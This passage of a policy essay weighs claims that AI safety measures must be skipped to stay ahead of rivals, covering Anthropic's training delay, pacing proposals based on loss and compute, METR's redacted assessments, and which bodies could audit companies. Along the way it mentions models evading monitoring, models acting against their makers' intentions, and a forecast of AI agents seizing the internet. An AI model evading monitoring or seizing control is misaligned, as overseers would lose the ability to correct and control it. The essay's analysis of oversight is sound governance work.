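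The timing of Anthropic's delay makes it weaker evidence. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay on 30 November, 11 days after completing a share sale that raised $81 billion, so the announcement could not lower the price it had received. Amodei also said no incident had caused the delay, whereas OpenAI's September pause followed a series of incidents, one of which exposed users' images (凤凰网, *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展*, 2026). OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, but a company with a leak to fix might have paused anyway.

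Amodei began with a less drastic option. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois before he concluded that they were no longer enough. In September, he forecast that a swarm of AI agents could soon seize the internet. The public can check this between March and September 2027. If no swarm does so, he could still have been right that one was capable of it, but evaluators would have to measure that ability in a closed test.

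The proposals are weakest on what the delay would achieve. Anyone can calculate the cost of a six-week delay, but nobody has estimated how much safer the next model will be as a result. Opponents of safety laws who ignore the benefit of a test make the opposite mistake.

### How speakers can pass without deserving to

Once speakers know which evidence listeners want, they can supply something that resembles it. A company can commission three studies of China's progress and publish only the most alarming. A forecaster can say that China "could soon" take the lead, which no event can disprove. A company that wants to appear consistent can stop selling to a group that hardly bought from it.

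How large a delay seems depends on which lead the speaker compares it with. Three weeks is 12 per cent of a 26-week lead but 33 per cent of the 64-day gap that Raschka measured when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. A speaker can also count weeks that the company would have lost anyway because its chips arrived late. A government can claim to have tried a less risky alternative by offering its rival a treaty with inspections it knows the rival will refuse, and then reporting that diplomacy has failed. End dates fail when a legislature renews the measure every year without reading the evidence.

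Conditions for stopping need especially careful design, because a company often controls the measurements they depend on. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts that text, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

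Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but found drawbacks in using loss as the measure. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. By his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal scale of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

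Kaplan also warned that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. If the rule covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their makers' intentions. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Kaplan works for a competitor, and his capability scores are Anthropic's own, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

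Another approach is to limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company cuts that share from 66 per cent to 20 and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. The company would log every job its chips run and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen say their basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percentage points. A reported 20 per cent might then really be about 26, still far below 66.

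The company could also call research on more capable models "safety work". In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a definition that sometimes counts harmless work as capability research over one that misses real capability research. This makes cheating harder but discourages some useful work.

Critics can also misuse the tests. Someone determined to keep a safeguard can demand certainty about a rival's secret plans, or reject every estimate because its author once worked for the government. No warning could meet such a standard, so failing it would not be evidence against the warning. Critics should have to say beforehand which evidence would change their minds.

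### What secrecy hides

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of outside inspection. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said this was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

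That reason may be sound, since a published method can help a careless rival. But it also means that competition keeps evidence about the race from the public. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers could at least tell when a conclusion rested on evidence they couldn't see.

The missing details can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. But Anthropic's safety policy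 makes special promises about models that roughly double the pace of AI progress, and a reader of the public version would not have known how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

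Governments hide evidence too, as American officials did during the missile gap. A government today could have good reasons to keep secret how it knows what a Chinese laboratory is doing, but it could still publish its range of estimates and say which agencies disagree.

A rival's secrecy is harder to deal with, because nobody can force the rival to publish anything. Finding no sign of a secret project is strong evidence against one only if the search would probably have found it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project, and spies who would detect it 90 per cent of the time find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If they would detect it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 26 per cent. Satellites were good for finding Soviet missiles but poor for finding Soviet biological weapons. In 1980, a warning about a vast Soviet germ warfare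 programme would have been right, even though there was little independent evidence to support it.

### When dismissing a warning is the greater danger

A claim of necessity that fails the tests may still be true. Suppose true claims pass 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent, again starting from a 30 per cent chance that the claim is true. After a failure, that chance is still about 10 per cent, and listeners who rejected every failed claim would ignore one real threat in five.

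Whether 10 per cent is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ignoring a real threat would be nine times as bad as responding to a false one, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the threat is real exceeds 10 per cent. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, it has to exceed 50 per cent. People who warn about survival usually have the first situation in mind and forget that the response can be dangerous too. Releasing a model that helps terrorists make a weapon might be as bad as losing the lead. If so, the probability would have to be close to 50 per cent to justify skipping the test.

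If the probability is 10 per cent, a government can still pay for better intelligence, guard its companies' models and prepare a faster version of the safety test. It can wait until the probability is higher before cancelling the test.

### Who could run the tests

No existing body could run all seven. Government testing institutes such as CAISI and the UK AISI can measure Chinese models that anyone can download, and because they use different tests, each can check the other's results. They cannot examine models that Chinese companies keep private, so intelligence agencies have to estimate what those companies are hiding. A legislature could require the agencies to publish dissenting views along with their main conclusion. A second team of analysts can also help if it is required to make forecasts that can be scored later, since Team B's poor record shows that critics need the same scrutiny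 as the analysts they criticise.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies could run some of the tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures. With that access, they could also check whether a training run was really ready in November, which people outside the company can't do. For now, their access depends on Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic decides what they may publish. Amodei wants a law that would put evaluators inside every frontier developer. It could also give them a right to publish their conclusions while protecting technical secrets.

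A legislature's audit office would be well suited to keep the forecast records and compare what a company tells different committees. It could notice, for example, if a chip company told one committee that a month's delay would lose the race and another that selling chips to China was harmless. Courts can require a government to give reasons when it invokes national security against a company, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case, but they act after the event, and judges often defer to officials in wartime.

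These bodies also have to work quickly. If a review of a three-week test takes six months, the company will either have run the test or lost the lead before anyone knows whether its warning was sound. Legislators could set up the review process in advance, limit each review to ten working days, and keep the safeguard in force until the review is finished.
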